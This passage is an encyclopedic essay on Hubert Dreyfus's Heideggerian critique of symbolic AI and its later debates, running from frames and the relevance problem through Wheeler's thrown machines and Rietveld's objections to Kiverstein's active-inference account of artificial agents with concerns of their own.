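# Julian Kiverstein, Heideggerian cognitive science and the Dreyfus critique of AI

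## Dreyfus's case against symbolic AI, 1965 to 2007

Julian Kiverstein is a philosopher in Amsterdam who writes on the mind, artificial agents and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976). In 2012 he and the philosopher Michael Wheeler edited a volume on whether Heidegger's account of human life could guide a science of the mind. In 2022, with Michael Kirchhoff and Tom Froese, he took up what they call the problem of meaning, how to build agents that are the source of their own values, needs and goals. He has proposed how an artificial agent might come to have such concerns. Both works respond to Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017), an American philosopher who used Heidegger to argue that a machine working from stored symbols and rules could never tell what matters in an open-ended situation.

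### Thinking as symbol processing

In the early 1960s, Dreyfus was teaching theories of knowledge and perception at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus's students told him that the computer had made those theories obsolete. He discussed this with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist, and in 1963 accepted an invitation to evaluate the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research. He published a hostile paper in 1965 and a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972, and added long new introductions to the book in 1979 and 1992.

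Newell and Simon worked in symbolic AI, which stores facts and rules as explicit symbols and reasons by manipulating them. The philosopher John Haugeland later nicknamed it "Good Old-Fashioned AI". The symbols are representations, inner states that stand for something in the world and guide thought or action. By 1956 Newell and Simon had a computer solving simple puzzles and proving theorems in logic. Their General Problem Solver compared a description of the current situation with a description of the goal and applied whatever available operation reduced the difference.

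Newell and Simon concluded from results like these that a physical symbol system, meaning a device that stores and manipulates symbols, "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action" (quoted in Dreyfus and Dreyfus, *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, 1988). "Sufficient" means that any large enough system of this kind can be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including the human brain, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. Dreyfus argued against sufficiency by raising the relevance problem, which is how a system can pick out what matters without searching through all its stored knowledge. He argued against necessity by describing everyday human skill as something in which symbols play no part.

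### The relevance problem and the regress of frames

For a while, researchers could avoid the problem of relevance by writing programs for micro-worlds, artificial settings in which the programmer had decided beforehand which few features could matter. The best known of these programs, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, moved simulated blocks in response to English-like commands. Ordinary life was harder to handle, but Marvin Minsky, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, thought that a few million stored facts about objects and their functions would supply common sense. Looking back on that proposal in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) replied that the real difficulty had always been knowing which facts are relevant to the current situation, not storing them.

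The frame problem is the version of this that arises when something changes. Suppose a program holds a description of a classroom, and somebody writes on the blackboard. The program must update the state of the board, but the windows stay as they were, even if the words on the board are "open windows" (the example is Dreyfus's). A person in the room never considers whether the windows have changed. A program that reasons from its stored description has to infer that the windows, the desks and the temperature are unchanged, without checking each item, because the list has no natural end.

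In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) describes how a machine must use its stored knowledge. It has to classify the situation, search by rule for facts that could matter in situations of that class, and then deduce which of them matter here. Every added fact lengthens the search, so extra knowledge makes the task harder. For people, by contrast, knowing more about a person or a situation makes it easier for other relevant knowledge to come to mind.

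In 1973 Minsky proposed the frame as a remedy. A frame is a data structure that represents a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party. Its upper part holds what is always true of the situation, and its lower part has slots for particulars. Each slot starts with a default, which is what one would normally expect. A birthday frame might have slots for the food and the presents, with cake and wrapped toys as defaults. Once the frame is active, the program has a short list of things to check and can ignore other details, such as the colour of the carpet.

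Dreyfus's objection concerns how a program selects a frame. In a room with children, a cake and some parcels, the program needs the birthday frame to find the relevant facts. To select that frame from the thousands in its store, it must first recognise the room as a party, and not as a bakery's display or a charity toy collection. This requires attending to some features of the room and ignoring others. On Minsky's theory, frames sort relevant features from irrelevant ones, so the program needs a second frame for recognising parties. That frame does not suit every circumstance, since the same cake and parcels on a film set do not make a party. The program therefore needs a third frame to recognise when the second applies, a fourth to recognise when the third applies, and so on. Dreyfus called this "a regress of frames for recognizing relevant frames for recognizing relevant facts". Crease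 (2019), in *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*, dates this phrase to the 1972 book, but it comes from the 2007 paper, and Minsky had not yet proposed frames in 1972.

The regress depends on the premise that context must itself be represented. On this premise, a system needs a description of the kind of situation it is in before anything in the situation can count as relevant, and the regress starts however large the system's memory is. The regress does not arise for a creature that is already in a situation and responding to it, because the creature does not have to work out from a description which situation it is in. A programmer can also stop the regress more crudely, by wiring certain cues straight to the birthday frame, with no further frame to justify the step. The program then works for as long as the cues hold, but the programmer has made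 the judgement about what matters. Dreyfus would make this criticism of one machine after another.

The regress does not prove that symbolic AI is impossible, and Dreyfus admitted in 1992 that nobody had such a proof. By then he claimed that the research programme had reached a dead end and that nobody had given a good reason to expect it to recover.

### The hammer and skilled coping

Dreyfus took his denial of the premise from Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). Heidegger held that Dasein, his term for the kind of being that humans have, is involved in a world of tasks and equipment before it contemplates objects. A carpenter at work meets her hammer as ready-to-hand. She does not notice its properties; her attention, if it is anywhere, is on the nail and the job. If the hammer proves too heavy, it becomes un-ready-to-hand, an obstacle to the task, and she reaches for another. When she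 steps back and considers it as an object that weighs 600 grams wherever it is, it is present-at-hand. In Dreyfus's view, symbolic AI had modelled only the present-at-hand.

A programmer might answer that functions are facts too, and add "used for hammering" to the entry for hammers. Heidegger had anticipated this answer, and Dreyfus explains that such a label leaves out how hammers relate to nails, to building things and to the skill of hammering. If the programmer adds those connections as well, the program has more facts whose relevance it must establish.

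Dreyfus used the term "skilled coping" for fluent practical activity that people carry out without deliberation or rules. Gehrman and Schwenkler, in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, collect his examples, which include playing tennis, driving to the office and rolling over in bed. Dreyfus liked to cite the basketball player Larry Bird, who said he had often passed the ball and realised it only a moment later. Dreyfus held that in such cases the person responds directly to what the situation calls for, without relying on an inner picture of the goal.

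Dreyfus accepted that beginners follow rules, as when a chess novice counts material, and that experts watch what they are doing when they run into difficulty. But he denied that experts still follow the novice's rules unconsciously when, for example, a grandmaster sees the right move. He compared this to saying that anyone who learned to cycle with training wheels must now be riding on invisible ones. He also argued that every particular skill depends on background coping, a general familiarity with the world. In a familiar type of room, for instance, people ignore the dust, and they ignore the windows until it gets hot. This familiarity is know-how that people acquire by crawling and walking around many rooms, and Dreyfus thought it hopeless to convert it into a list of beliefs.

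This account of how expertise feels makes Newell and Simon's claim that intelligence requires a symbol system look like an assumption, but it does not refute the claim. It leaves open what mechanism produces expertise, and fluent behaviour might still come from unconscious symbol processing. Critics raised this objection at the time, and for some years the Dreyfus brothers could offer little in reply beyond speculation about holograms in the brain, which Hubert later conceded was unconvincing.

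### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, had already argued against relying on introspection in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He insisted that the experience of playing chess is no guide to how a machine must play it, and little guide to how the brain does. His memo is rude and often funny, and on several points his arguments are stronger than Dreyfus's.

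Dreyfus had argued that computers would take too long to search enormous lists. Papert observed that Dreyfus was imagining only one method, reading the list item by item, when even a telephone directory is faster to search because its names are in order. Dreyfus kept concluding from the failure of one algorithm that no algorithm could succeed. He also drew conclusions about all digital computers from the machines of the first decade, and never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

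Dreyfus also used the example of betting on a racehorse. A bettor normally considers the horse's age, jockey and past performance, but the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner. Dreyfus argued that a machine that left out such things would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert replied that any other human would too, and that Dreyfus had switched from ordinary intelligence to an infallible kind that nobody has. Papert also arranged a chess game between Dreyfus, who had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and a program by Richard Greenblatt. Dreyfus lost, and protested that he had been describing the programs of the day, not making a prediction.

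Papert was right that a list of failed programs cannot establish the limits of programming, and Dreyfus's early papers relied heavily on such a list. Papert's points are weaker against the relevance problem. An ordered phone directory lets someone find a name's number quickly, but that person must already know whom to call. Papert himself thought that intelligence emerges from knowledge and operations on knowledge, so a truly intelligent system would have to be large.

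Douglas Lenat tested a view of that kind with Cyc, a ten-year project to write down the millions of things that encyclopedias take for granted, such as that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is there too. Lenat gave it a 60 percent chance of success. If searches became slow, he planned to find out what further knowledge people use to narrow them and add that to the system. Dreyfus answered that this knowledge would consist of more facts, and the system would have the same problem selecting among them. This is the regress again, and Papert's remarks about size and search speed do not resolve it.

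### The first "Heideggerian" machines

By the late 1980s some engineers at MIT had given up detailed inner models of the world. Rodney Brooks built robots that kept consulting their sensors instead of an internal map. Because a robot with no stored description has nothing that can go out of date, Brooks concluded that his machines could handle the frame problem. He denied that Heidegger had influenced him. Dreyfus called the approach an important advance but rejected Brooks's conclusion. He argued that the robots never face the frame problem, because they respond only to a small, fixed set of features that their sensors can detect, and nothing that happens to them changes which features are significant.

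Philip Agre and David Chapman acknowledged Heidegger, and Dreyfus traced their work to a talk he gave at the laboratory in 1986. Their program Pengi played a computer game in which the player and some penguins kick deadly blocks of ice at each other. Pengi represents things by their current role for the agent. Chapman's example of such a "deictic" representation is the-cup-I-am-drinking-from, which picks out different cups depending on who is drinking and when. Dreyfus thought that Agre had understood the ready-to-hand better than he had himself. Dreyfus had taken it to be a class of objects, equipment, but Heidegger meant something closer to a pull towards some action, such as writing, sitting or going out.

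The programmer of the program Pengi had decided in advance what was relevant to it. When a block in the right role comes close, a rule triggers the kick. In 1992 Dreyfus wrote that "the programmer has predigested the domain", and in 2007 he added that the program involves no skill or learning and called it a dead end. He was equally critical of Wheeler's proposal to keep some representations within a Heideggerian science, and put his hopes in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how a rabbit's brain learns.

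Dreyfus makes the same complaint about Brooks's and Agre's machines, that experience does not change what either machine treats as relevant.

### Neural networks and the right way to generalise

A neural network does at least learn. It consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In the kind Dreyfus mainly discussed, a trainer supplies example inputs paired with correct outputs, and a procedure adjusts the connections until the network's outputs are close to the correct ones, so nobody has to write rules for the task. Dreyfus and Dreyfus welcomed this in 1988 because a network that behaves well without a theory of its domain would suggest that people can too. In 1992 Dreyfus cited NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce printed English. Researchers who examined it found no consistent higher-order features across training runs that began from different random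 connections.

The brothers' doubt was about generalisation. An intelligent network must respond to new inputs as it did to old ones of the same type, but inputs can be grouped into types in more than one way. Puzzles that ask for the next number in a sequence, for example, always have more than one possible answer, though most people find the same answer natural. When a network does something unexpected, its designer can say that it failed to generalise, but one could equally say that it was following a different definition of the type. Dreyfus illustrated this with an army network that had supposedly learned to spot tanks in a forest but had really learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that this probably never happened, but the logical point does not depend on the story.

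Designers can restrict a network to the generalisations they consider reasonable. The Dreyfus brothers replied that such a network exhibits its designers' intelligence and will lack the common sense to adapt to another context. In 1988 they wrote that network modelling "may simply be getting a deserved chance to fail", and that perhaps a network needs the size, architecture and initial connections of a human brain to share people's sense of appropriate generalisation. They were firmer about a network that learns from its own experience instead of from what a trainer selects. They said it "must share our needs, desires, and emotions" and have a humanlike body that is vulnerable to injury. Their claim is that a network can learn and generalise, but will not generalise as people do unless it is like people in the ways that matter. This is narrower than the usual summary, that Dreyfus thought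 neural networks would fail.

Dreyfus's argument is weakest where it moves from human generalisation to a human body. Neither text shows that having such a body is the only way to acquire the similarities people notice, though bodies surely do shape them. Dreyfus's example is that people see symmetric objects as alike. A television programme that set Dreyfus against Lenat offered the mind of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, as a counterexample. She was blind from birth, used a wheelchair and could not read braille with her hands, but had acquired common sense from books that others read to her. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had feelings, social skills and a body that could move around in the world. That is fair, but it narrows his claim, because it means that neither sight nor skilled hands are essential.

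Dreyfus had a better argument about reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error using a score for its actions. One such program reached the level of a good tournament backgammon player after playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Dreyfus called the method "a small step in the right direction", but objected that somebody has to write the rule that produces the score. A game's objective determines that rule, but no such rule exists for human life, and people do not need one because their needs, desires and emotions give them a direct sense of how things are going. The program has no such stake in the outcome, and a better way of sorting inputs would not give it one.

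### A body and needs like ours

Dreyfus ended the 2007 paper with the same demand. He wrote that even with a sound model of the brain, programmers would have to include "a model of a body very much like ours", covering what people want and need, what pleases and hurts them, how they move and the culture they grew up in. Otherwise the project "can't get off the ground". He saw no chance that supercomputers holding such detailed models would ever be built.

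In 1988 the brothers had said that a network must have a humanlike body, but in 2007 Dreyfus asked for a model of one inside the program, so he was not requiring a biological body. The machine he ruled out was one for which things are significant in the particular way they are for human beings, and which could learn to act intelligently in the human world. In a note to the 2007 paper, he says that he is setting uniquely human meaning aside to concentrate on the significance people share with animals. His main example is a rabbit, to which carrots matter even though it has no human desires or cultural background. An artificial agent might likewise have needs that differ from ours, and the paper's closing demand gives no reason to think such an agent couldn't be built.

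## The 2012 volume and its dispute over relevance

In 2007, Dreyfus concluded that Heideggerian AI had failed, but he still hoped for a Heideggerian science of the brain. In *Heidegger and Cognitive Science* (Palgrave Macmillan, 2012), Kiverstein and Wheeler brought together philosophers who disagreed about whether such a science is possible and what it would look like. The book includes a full version of Dreyfus's 2007 paper, which criticises Wheeler, and Wheeler's reply. Kiverstein and Wheeler present Heidegger as a source of concepts for research on how thinking depends on brain, body and surroundings together. They also acknowledge that readers usually take him to deny that science can give more than a limited account of human existence.

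In his opening chapter, "What is Heideggerian Cognitive Science?", Kiverstein thinks that the idea of the mind as a computer remains central to cognitive science, but that researchers are gradually replacing the view that thinking happens wholly inside the head with one that gives brain, body and world equal roles. He also reports Dreyfus's case against symbolic AI, which he takes to show that computers that work from rules and representations are unlikely to cope flexibly with open-ended situations. This conclusion applies only to computers of that kind, so it leaves room for a science of some other mechanism.

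### Can there be a science of Dasein?

Masís (2015), in *The Primacy of Phenomenology Over Cognitivism*, sets out the argument of Matthew Ratcliffe's chapter, "There Can be No Cognitive Science of Dasein". Scientists ask what is the case, so they must already grasp the difference between something's being the case and its not being the case. This requires some understanding of what it is to be. Human beings have this understanding, so a complete account of them must include it. But science describes things as present-at-hand objects, and neither the world in which people come across such objects nor their sense of belonging to that world is itself an object. Ratcliffe concludes that scientists rely on something that their own explanations cannot include.

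Wheeler, in *Naturalizing Dasein and other (Alleged) Heresies*, illustrates this sense of belonging with his laptop. He understands it as something for editing text. He edits text to finish a document by a deadline, and he tries to meet deadlines because he wants to be a good academic. Someone who weighs the laptop ignores all this. On Ratcliffe's view, she can ignore these connections only because she was already familiar with them. Weighing things is also a practice, and it makes sense only to somebody who is already at home in a world.

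Andrea Rehberg based a different objection on Heidegger's later writings. She argued that modern science turns whatever it studies into an object for measurement and technical control, which hides other ways of making sense of it, such as cultural or religious ones. A cognitive scientist who treats people this way will miss what Heidegger wanted to understand about them. A researcher could stop treating people as objects, but Rehberg thought the result would no longer be science.

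Wheeler replied with a distinction from the philosopher John McDowell. Constitutive understanding concerns what a phenomenon is, such as what it is for a creature to be at home in its world, while enabling understanding concerns what causes it. Philosophers mainly seek the first and scientists the second. Wheeler holds that neither reduces to the other, though each can correct the other. For example, philosophers may point out that people see an object as having a far side even though they never see all its sides at once, and a science of perception then has to explain this. McDowell's example of a correction from science is a creature that seems to perceive its surroundings richly, until scientists open its head and find only uniform jelly. People would then have reason to doubt that its perception is as rich as it seemed.

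Wheeler used the distinction against both critics. He argued that causal explanation hides what people are only if somebody offers it as an account of what a human life is, and a cognitive scientist need not do that. Scientists can also look for the causes of the sense of belonging even though they have that sense while they work, just as an eye surgeon can find out how eyes work even though she needs her own to study them.

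This brings Wheeler closer to Ratcliffe than the title of Ratcliffe's chapter suggests. Ratcliffe wanted to establish an in-principle limit on what cognitive science can achieve, and Wheeler accepts one when he says that even a finished cognitive science of Dasein would be complete only about causes. They still disagree about whether causal findings could change the philosophy. Wheeler expects philosophers to revise claims that conflict with well-supported science. He argues that Heidegger allowed for this by treating the conditions of human understanding as historical and therefore open to change. Masís finds the idea of revising such conditions on empirical evidence as absurd as asking for the causal properties of numbers. Wheeler's argument is incomplete, because even if the conditions change over time, it does not follow that an experiment could show a description of them to be wrong.

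Suarez (2017) later raised a further difficulty in *A dilemma for Heideggerian cognitive science*. If subjectivity depends on the brain but does not reduce to it, a Heideggerian science of subjectivity will either leave this dependence unexplained or explain it by laws with no clear place in science. Researchers could settle for a Heideggerian psychology instead, which might explain how psychological abilities come about but not why there is subjectivity at all. The ability to tell what is relevant is a psychological ability, so Wheeler could accept the more modest programme and still pursue Dreyfus's problem.

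Dreyfus was on Wheeler's side of this dispute. *Naturalizing Dasein* (Masís 2014) points out that Dreyfus's enthusiasm for Freeman's work on the brain committed him to a kind of naturalism too. Dreyfus and Wheeler disagreed about the mechanism.

### Thrown machines

Both men thought the regress Dreyfus had described prevents a system from finding out what is relevant by first representing its context. Wheeler therefore looked for mechanisms that never have to work out which context they are in. He called them thrown machines, after Heidegger's description of people as thrown into a world that already matters to them. Each is a special-purpose coupling of brain, body and surroundings, activated only by input relevant to it.

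His main example is a robot that Inman Harvey and colleagues produced in 1994 by artificial evolution, a method in which a computer varies a population of designs and keeps those that perform best. The robot had to approach a triangle, but not a rectangle, in wildly varying light. The successful design relied on the position of two light receptors. When the robot faced the sloping edge of the triangle, the first receptor usually gave a low signal and the second a high one. Almost nothing else in the arena produced this combination. The robot drove straight ahead when it received this combination and otherwise turned on the spot, so it kept turning until it found the triangle and then drove towards it.

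The robot sometimes started towards the rectangle by mistake, because an edge of the rectangle produced a similar pair of signals from certain angles. As the robot got closer, the first receptor's signal became high, which would not have happened in front of the triangle. The robot then began to turn again, and almost always found the triangle next.

The robot does this without a map or a plan. It relies heavily on the position of its receptors and the shapes in the arena, and Wheeler expects that it would fail in an arena with other sloping edges. He sees it as a simple model of skilled coping, in which a person senses that something is slightly off and adjusts without thinking, though he calls the step from robots to people hazardous. Dreyfus's complaint about Brooks's robots also applies here. Although evolution found the cue, the experimenters chose the triangle as its target, and the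 mechanism gives the robot no way to start pursuing anything else.

Thrown machines can also contain representations. Wheeler cites a robot built by Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues (1992) that registers obstacles as regions to avoid, at rough bearings from its own body. Dreyfus objected that any approach using representations has to face the frame problem. Wheeler answered that the regress arises only when a system uses representations to specify its context, which this robot does not do. He also observed that Dreyfus gave representations a role in practical problem-solving, when equipment breaks or gets in the way. Wheeler is right about this, and it shifts the disagreement to background coping. For Dreyfus, practical problem-solving also depends on background coping, so a Heideggerian science has to explain it.

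Wheeler divided the relevance problem into two parts: relevance within a context and switching between contexts. Somebody typing a letter, for example, has to respond to the words and keys that matter for the letter, but she also has to stop typing if she smells smoke. Wheeler claimed that thrown machines can explain how people act appropriately within a context. He thought that part of the answer for switching might lie in what the philosopher Andy Clark had called continuous reciprocal causation. In such a system, many parts constantly shape one another, so no part has a fixed role and the whole system can reorganise itself.

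### Freeman's rabbits

Dreyfus found his mechanism in Freeman's research on rabbits' sense of smell, which Wheeler regards as a study of continuous reciprocal causation. Freeman described brain activity in terms of attractors, patterns that a changing system tends to settle into, which together form an attractor landscape. When a rabbit sniffs, its brain activity settles into a pattern shaped by its earlier experiences with that smell. In *Context-switching and responsiveness to real relevance*, Erik Rietveld, a philosopher who later worked with Kiverstein, writes that Freeman took this pattern to correspond to an affordance rather than to represent an odour. An affordance is a possibility for action that the environment offers a creature, such as food to eat or a predator to run from. When the animal learns a new smell, its patterns for other smells change too.

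The animal's needs also prepare its senses before any smell arrives. Freeman called this preafference. Activity in the limbic system, a group of brain structures involved in emotion and memory, makes the areas that process smell more responsive to some odours than others. In Dreyfus's example, a male animal that has just eaten and is ready to mate becomes less sensitive to the smell of food and more sensitive to the smell of females.

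Freeman held that the whole landscape collapses and re-forms with every sniff. Dreyfus extended the model to people and supposed that in them this happens with every shift of attention. He also suggested that attractors for other familiar situations keep influencing the brain's current activity, which would leave a person absorbed in one task ready to respond to something outside it.

Wheeler asked whether the shift of attention causes the new landscape or results from it. If the shift comes first, Dreyfus has not explained it, and people often shift their attention because they have already grasped that the situation is changing. If the new landscape comes first, Dreyfus has to explain why brain activity settles into the attractor that is relevant now rather than another that past experience has made significant. Either way, he takes for granted the sensitivity to relevance that he set out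 to explain.

Preafference gives Dreyfus a partial answer. A hungry rabbit does not have to work out that food is relevant, because its hunger has already made it more responsive to the smell, so no regress starts. But this explanation depends on a need tied fairly directly to a class of smells. It is much harder to see which need would lead someone halfway through a joke to notice a listener's face and change the subject.

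Wheeler admitted that his own proposal has the same gap. A system whose parts constantly reshape one another is flexible, but nothing guarantees that its flexible behaviour will be relevant. He described the account of how people switch contexts as "radically unfinished". He claimed only one advantage over Dreyfus, which was that he could still use thrown machines to explain activity within a context. Dreyfus relied on the same brain dynamics for every kind of coping, so the gap affected his whole account.

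### Patients who use whatever they see

Rietveld denied that Wheeler had this advantage. He argued that nothing is really relevant within a context unless it is relevant in the individual's whole situation. One of Wheeler's examples of a special-purpose coupling was the female cricket, which responds selectively to a male's song. Rietveld replied that if she is starving or a predator has just arrived, mating is the wrong response, and an intelligent one would take the hunger or the predator into account.

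Rietveld's evidence about people came from utilization behaviour, a condition that the neurologist François Lhermitte described in 1983. Patients who have it, usually after frontal lobe damage, pick up and use familiar objects on sight, even after an examiner has told them not to. A patient may put on glasses he does not need, eat the examiner's apple, or start to undress on seeing a bed in someone else's house. The patients perform these actions correctly. They also seem untroubled by how inappropriate the actions are, although Rietveld notes that researchers have often not tested for distress in a standard way.

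Rietveld thought that such patients show what people would be like if they had only relevance within a context. He supported this with a widely accepted hypothesis that the damage frees the lateral premotor system, which responds to objects in view, from restraint by the medial premotor system, which generates action from a person's own motives. Rietveld suggested that thrown machines, if people have them, would probably belong to the lateral system. He then used Freeman's work to argue that the lateral system depends on the medial one, which normally tunes the senses to what matters before an object appears. He also cited akinetic mutism, in which patients with large lesions of the medial frontal cortex neither speak nor act, even though their lateral premotor cortex is undamaged.

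Wheeler answered that a thrown machine includes more than brain tissue. In the triangle robot, the position of the sensors and the shapes in the arena also belong to the mechanism, so a region of cortex could be at most part of a thrown machine. He also saw no conflict between thrown machines and earlier tuning. A brain might reorganise itself as a whole and then, for a time, run a special-purpose routine that operates on its own. He thought the patients had either a faulty thrown machine or a broken link between the machine and the processes that should prepare it.

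The reply about tuning is a good one, because a routine may depend on the rest of the brain to prepare it and still operate independently once it starts, as an alarm clock does after someone sets it. Rietveld also placed thrown machines in the lateral system based on his own guess about what Wheeler had in mind, and he urged caution in drawing conclusions about normal behaviour from a disorder.

Wheeler's account of the patients is less convincing, because it exposes a problem in his definition of a thrown machine, which says that only relevant input sets the machine off. If any bed counts as relevant input for undressing, then the patient's machine works perfectly even when he undresses in a stranger's house. To call the machine faulty, Wheeler has to count a bed as relevant only when it would be appropriate to use it now. But then a working machine has to be sensitive to whose house it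 is. Rietveld had anticipated this reply, and asked whether the context should also include how tired the person is, whether he needs the toilet and whether the building is on fire. If all of these count, the context in which the machine works is the person's whole situation, and the definition assumes the sensitivity to relevance that thrown machines were supposed to explain.

Rietveld therefore has the stronger argument about Wheeler's division. He is less convincing when he concludes that continuous reciprocal causation is the basis of all sensitivity to relevance in skilled activity. He argued that Wheeler should accept this because Wheeler already accepted it for switching between contexts, but in the 2012 chapter Wheeler accepts such causation only as part of an explanation of switching. Evidence that people respond to their whole situation does not show how they do it. To explain why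 one attractor prevails over the others, Rietveld offers only past learning and preafference, which work best for needs like hunger.

Wheeler conceded that the widening of contexts was "a genuine risk" to his position. To keep his division, he would need a theory of how people's cognitive systems determine where one context ends and another begins, which he called a Herculean challenge. He thought that giving it up would mean admitting that the Heideggerian science of relevance had barely begun. He kept the division and described his choice as a bet.

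## Kiverstein on artificial agents with concerns of their own, 2014 to 2022

After the 2012 volume, Kiverstein took up the question of relevance with Rietveld, and in 2014 they published an account of skilled coping based on affordances, or possibilities for action. A kitchen offers a cook many affordances, such as sharpening a knife, wiping the counter or reading the label on the flour, but hardly any of them attract her. When a pan starts to boil over, she turns to the stove at once. This pull is called a solicitation. The affordances that matter to her at that moment make up her field of relevant affordances. Rietveld and Kiverstein use the term "skilled intentionality" for responding to several of these together, as she does when she lowers the heat while keeping an eye on the sauce.

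This description of skilled coping leaves an engineer with a problem. The pan attracts the cook because she wants the dinner to be good. A machine that wanted nothing would have no reason to turn to the pan rather than the flour.

### The problem of meaning

In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) ask how engineers could build an agent with goals of its own. Kiverstein wrote the manuscript, and his co-authors commented on it. In 2012 he had reported Dreyfus's case against symbolic AI, but here he himself argues that the relevance problem arises for the many AI systems that learn an internal model of their surroundings and use it to plan.

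The paper treats meaning and relevance as the same thing and distinguishes them from information, which it defines as statistical correlation. A tree's rings correlate with its age, for example, but mean nothing to the tree. Similarly, Kiverstein and his co-authors think that what a computer processes has meaning only for the people who use it.

Their solution comes from enactive cognitive science, which explains mind and life with the same concepts. One of these concepts is autonomy. A system is autonomous if each of its processes enables at least one other process in the system and depends on at least one other. In a cell, for instance, chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough to react. The cell is also precarious, because these processes break down without one another.

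The other concept is adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect that it is heading towards breaking down and change course before it does. An animal that looks for food before its energy runs out is adaptive in this sense. Events can be good or bad for a system that is both autonomous and adaptive, whatever an observer thinks of them. Kiverstein and his co-authors call this having a point of view.

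### Habits in place of a metabolism

Engineers have found it hard to build a machine that physically produces itself. In 2003 Ezequiel Di Paolo, an enactive theorist, suggested getting around this by giving robots mechanisms "for acquiring a way of life, that is, with habits". Kiverstein and colleagues adopt his suggestion. A smoker's habit depends on her nerves, her muscles and a supply of cigarettes, and the way these work together depends on her smoking regularly. If she stops for long enough, the habit dies out. The habit is therefore precarious, as a cell is, although it does nothing for her survival and may shorten her life. An agent has sensorimotor autonomy when its patterns of behaviour sustain one another in this way.

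A robot with such habits would have something to maintain, so situations would be good or bad for it depending on whether they helped keep its habits going. Its past activity would already have shaped what it responds to, so it would not have to record neutral facts and then calculate which ones matter. It would therefore avoid Dreyfus's regress.

But habits can also make people less sensitive to relevance. Rietveld's patients, who put on glasses they did not need, were following ordinary habits at the wrong time. Kiverstein and his co-authors have a partial answer, because on their view the stability of the agent's whole repertoire of habits matters, not the stability of any single habit. They say little about how a repertoire determines which habit gives way when two conflict.

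### Free energy and expected free energy

To describe such an agent mathematically, the paper turns to the free energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The principle concerns systems that keep their organisation in a changing environment. Such systems keep returning to a limited range of states: fish stay in water, and human body temperature stays near 37°C. A sensory state counts as surprising if it is improbable for a creature of that kind, whether or not the creature feels surprised. A system cannot calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can calculate free energy, *F*, which is never lower than surprise:

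*F* = KL[*Q*(*x*) ‖ *P*(*x* | *o*)] − ln *P*(*o*)

Here *o* is an observation and *x* stands for its unknown causes. *P*(*o*) is the probability the system's model assigns to the observation, and −ln *P*(*o*) is the surprise. *Q*(*x*) is the system's current estimate of the causes, and *P*(*x* | *o*) is the estimate that exact reasoning would give. KL measures how far apart these estimates are and is never negative. A system can lower *F* by improving its estimate or by acting to bring about observations that are probable under its model.

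Linson, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *The Active Inference Approach to Ecological Perception*, give the example of someone visiting a university campus for the first time. She expects it to have a café because other campuses have had one. She can explore to find it, and later use what she has learned to get there quickly. Kiverstein, Rietveld and Jelle Bruineberg had already interpreted the theory in terms of skills. As Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) summarise their view in *Laying down a forking path*, the system's internal activity is a readiness to act, and having a good model of one's surroundings consists in having the skills to deal with them. This differs from the view of Dreyfus's opponents, who thought that intelligence requires an inner picture of the world, although the café example may sound like their view.

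Active inference applies these ideas to choosing actions. An agent's goals take the form of expectations, so an agent that prefers food has a model in which finding food is probable. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, define the expected free energy of an action *u*, which in simplified notation is:

*G*(*u*) ≈ −E[ln *P*(*o*)] − E[ln *Q*(*x* | *o*, *u*) − ln *Q*(*x* | *u*)]

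E is an average over what the agent predicts will happen if it does *u*, and *P*(*o*) is higher for observations the agent prefers. *Q*(*x* | *u*) is the agent's predicted estimate of the unknowns before it sees the action's result, and *Q*(*x* | *o*, *u*) is its estimate afterwards. The first term is low when the action is likely to lead to preferred outcomes. The second average is the information the agent expects to gain, and subtracting it lowers *G*. The agent favours the action with the lowest *G*.

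Suppose an agent's model gives finding food a probability of 0.9 and finding none 0.1. Then −ln *P*(*o*) is 0.105 for food and 2.303 for no food. The agent can visit a familiar patch, where it finds food 70 percent of the time and has nothing left to learn. It can also visit an unfamiliar patch, which it considers equally likely to always have food or never have any.

| Action | −E[ln *P*(*o*)] | Information gained | *G* |
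|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the familiar patch | 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Visit the unfamiliar patch | 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 2.303 = 1.20 | ln 2 = 0.69 | 0.51 |

The agent goes to the unfamiliar patch, even though it is less likely to find food there, because a single visit will reveal whether the patch is full. If the patch is empty, *G* for going back there rises to 2.30, and the agent returns to the familiar one. The choice also depends on how strongly the agent prefers food. If the probability of food in its model is 0.99 instead of 0.9, *G* is 1.39 for the familiar patch and 1.61 for the unfamiliar one, so the agent never explores. The formula does not determine this probability, so in a simulation the designer usually sets it.

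### Pendulums and simulated bacteria

Free energy also applies to many nonliving things. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam affect each other through it until they swing in time, and a physicist can describe each as inferring the other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere active inference" and stress that it is only a description, since neither pendulum can change its relation to its surroundings. In "adaptive active inference", an agent compares possible sequences of actions and chooses the one with the lowest expected free energy.

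The paper's argument requires this distinction because swinging in time does not matter to a pendulum. But selecting among futures is not enough for having concerns either. A chess program selects among futures, but its programmers gave it the aim of winning.

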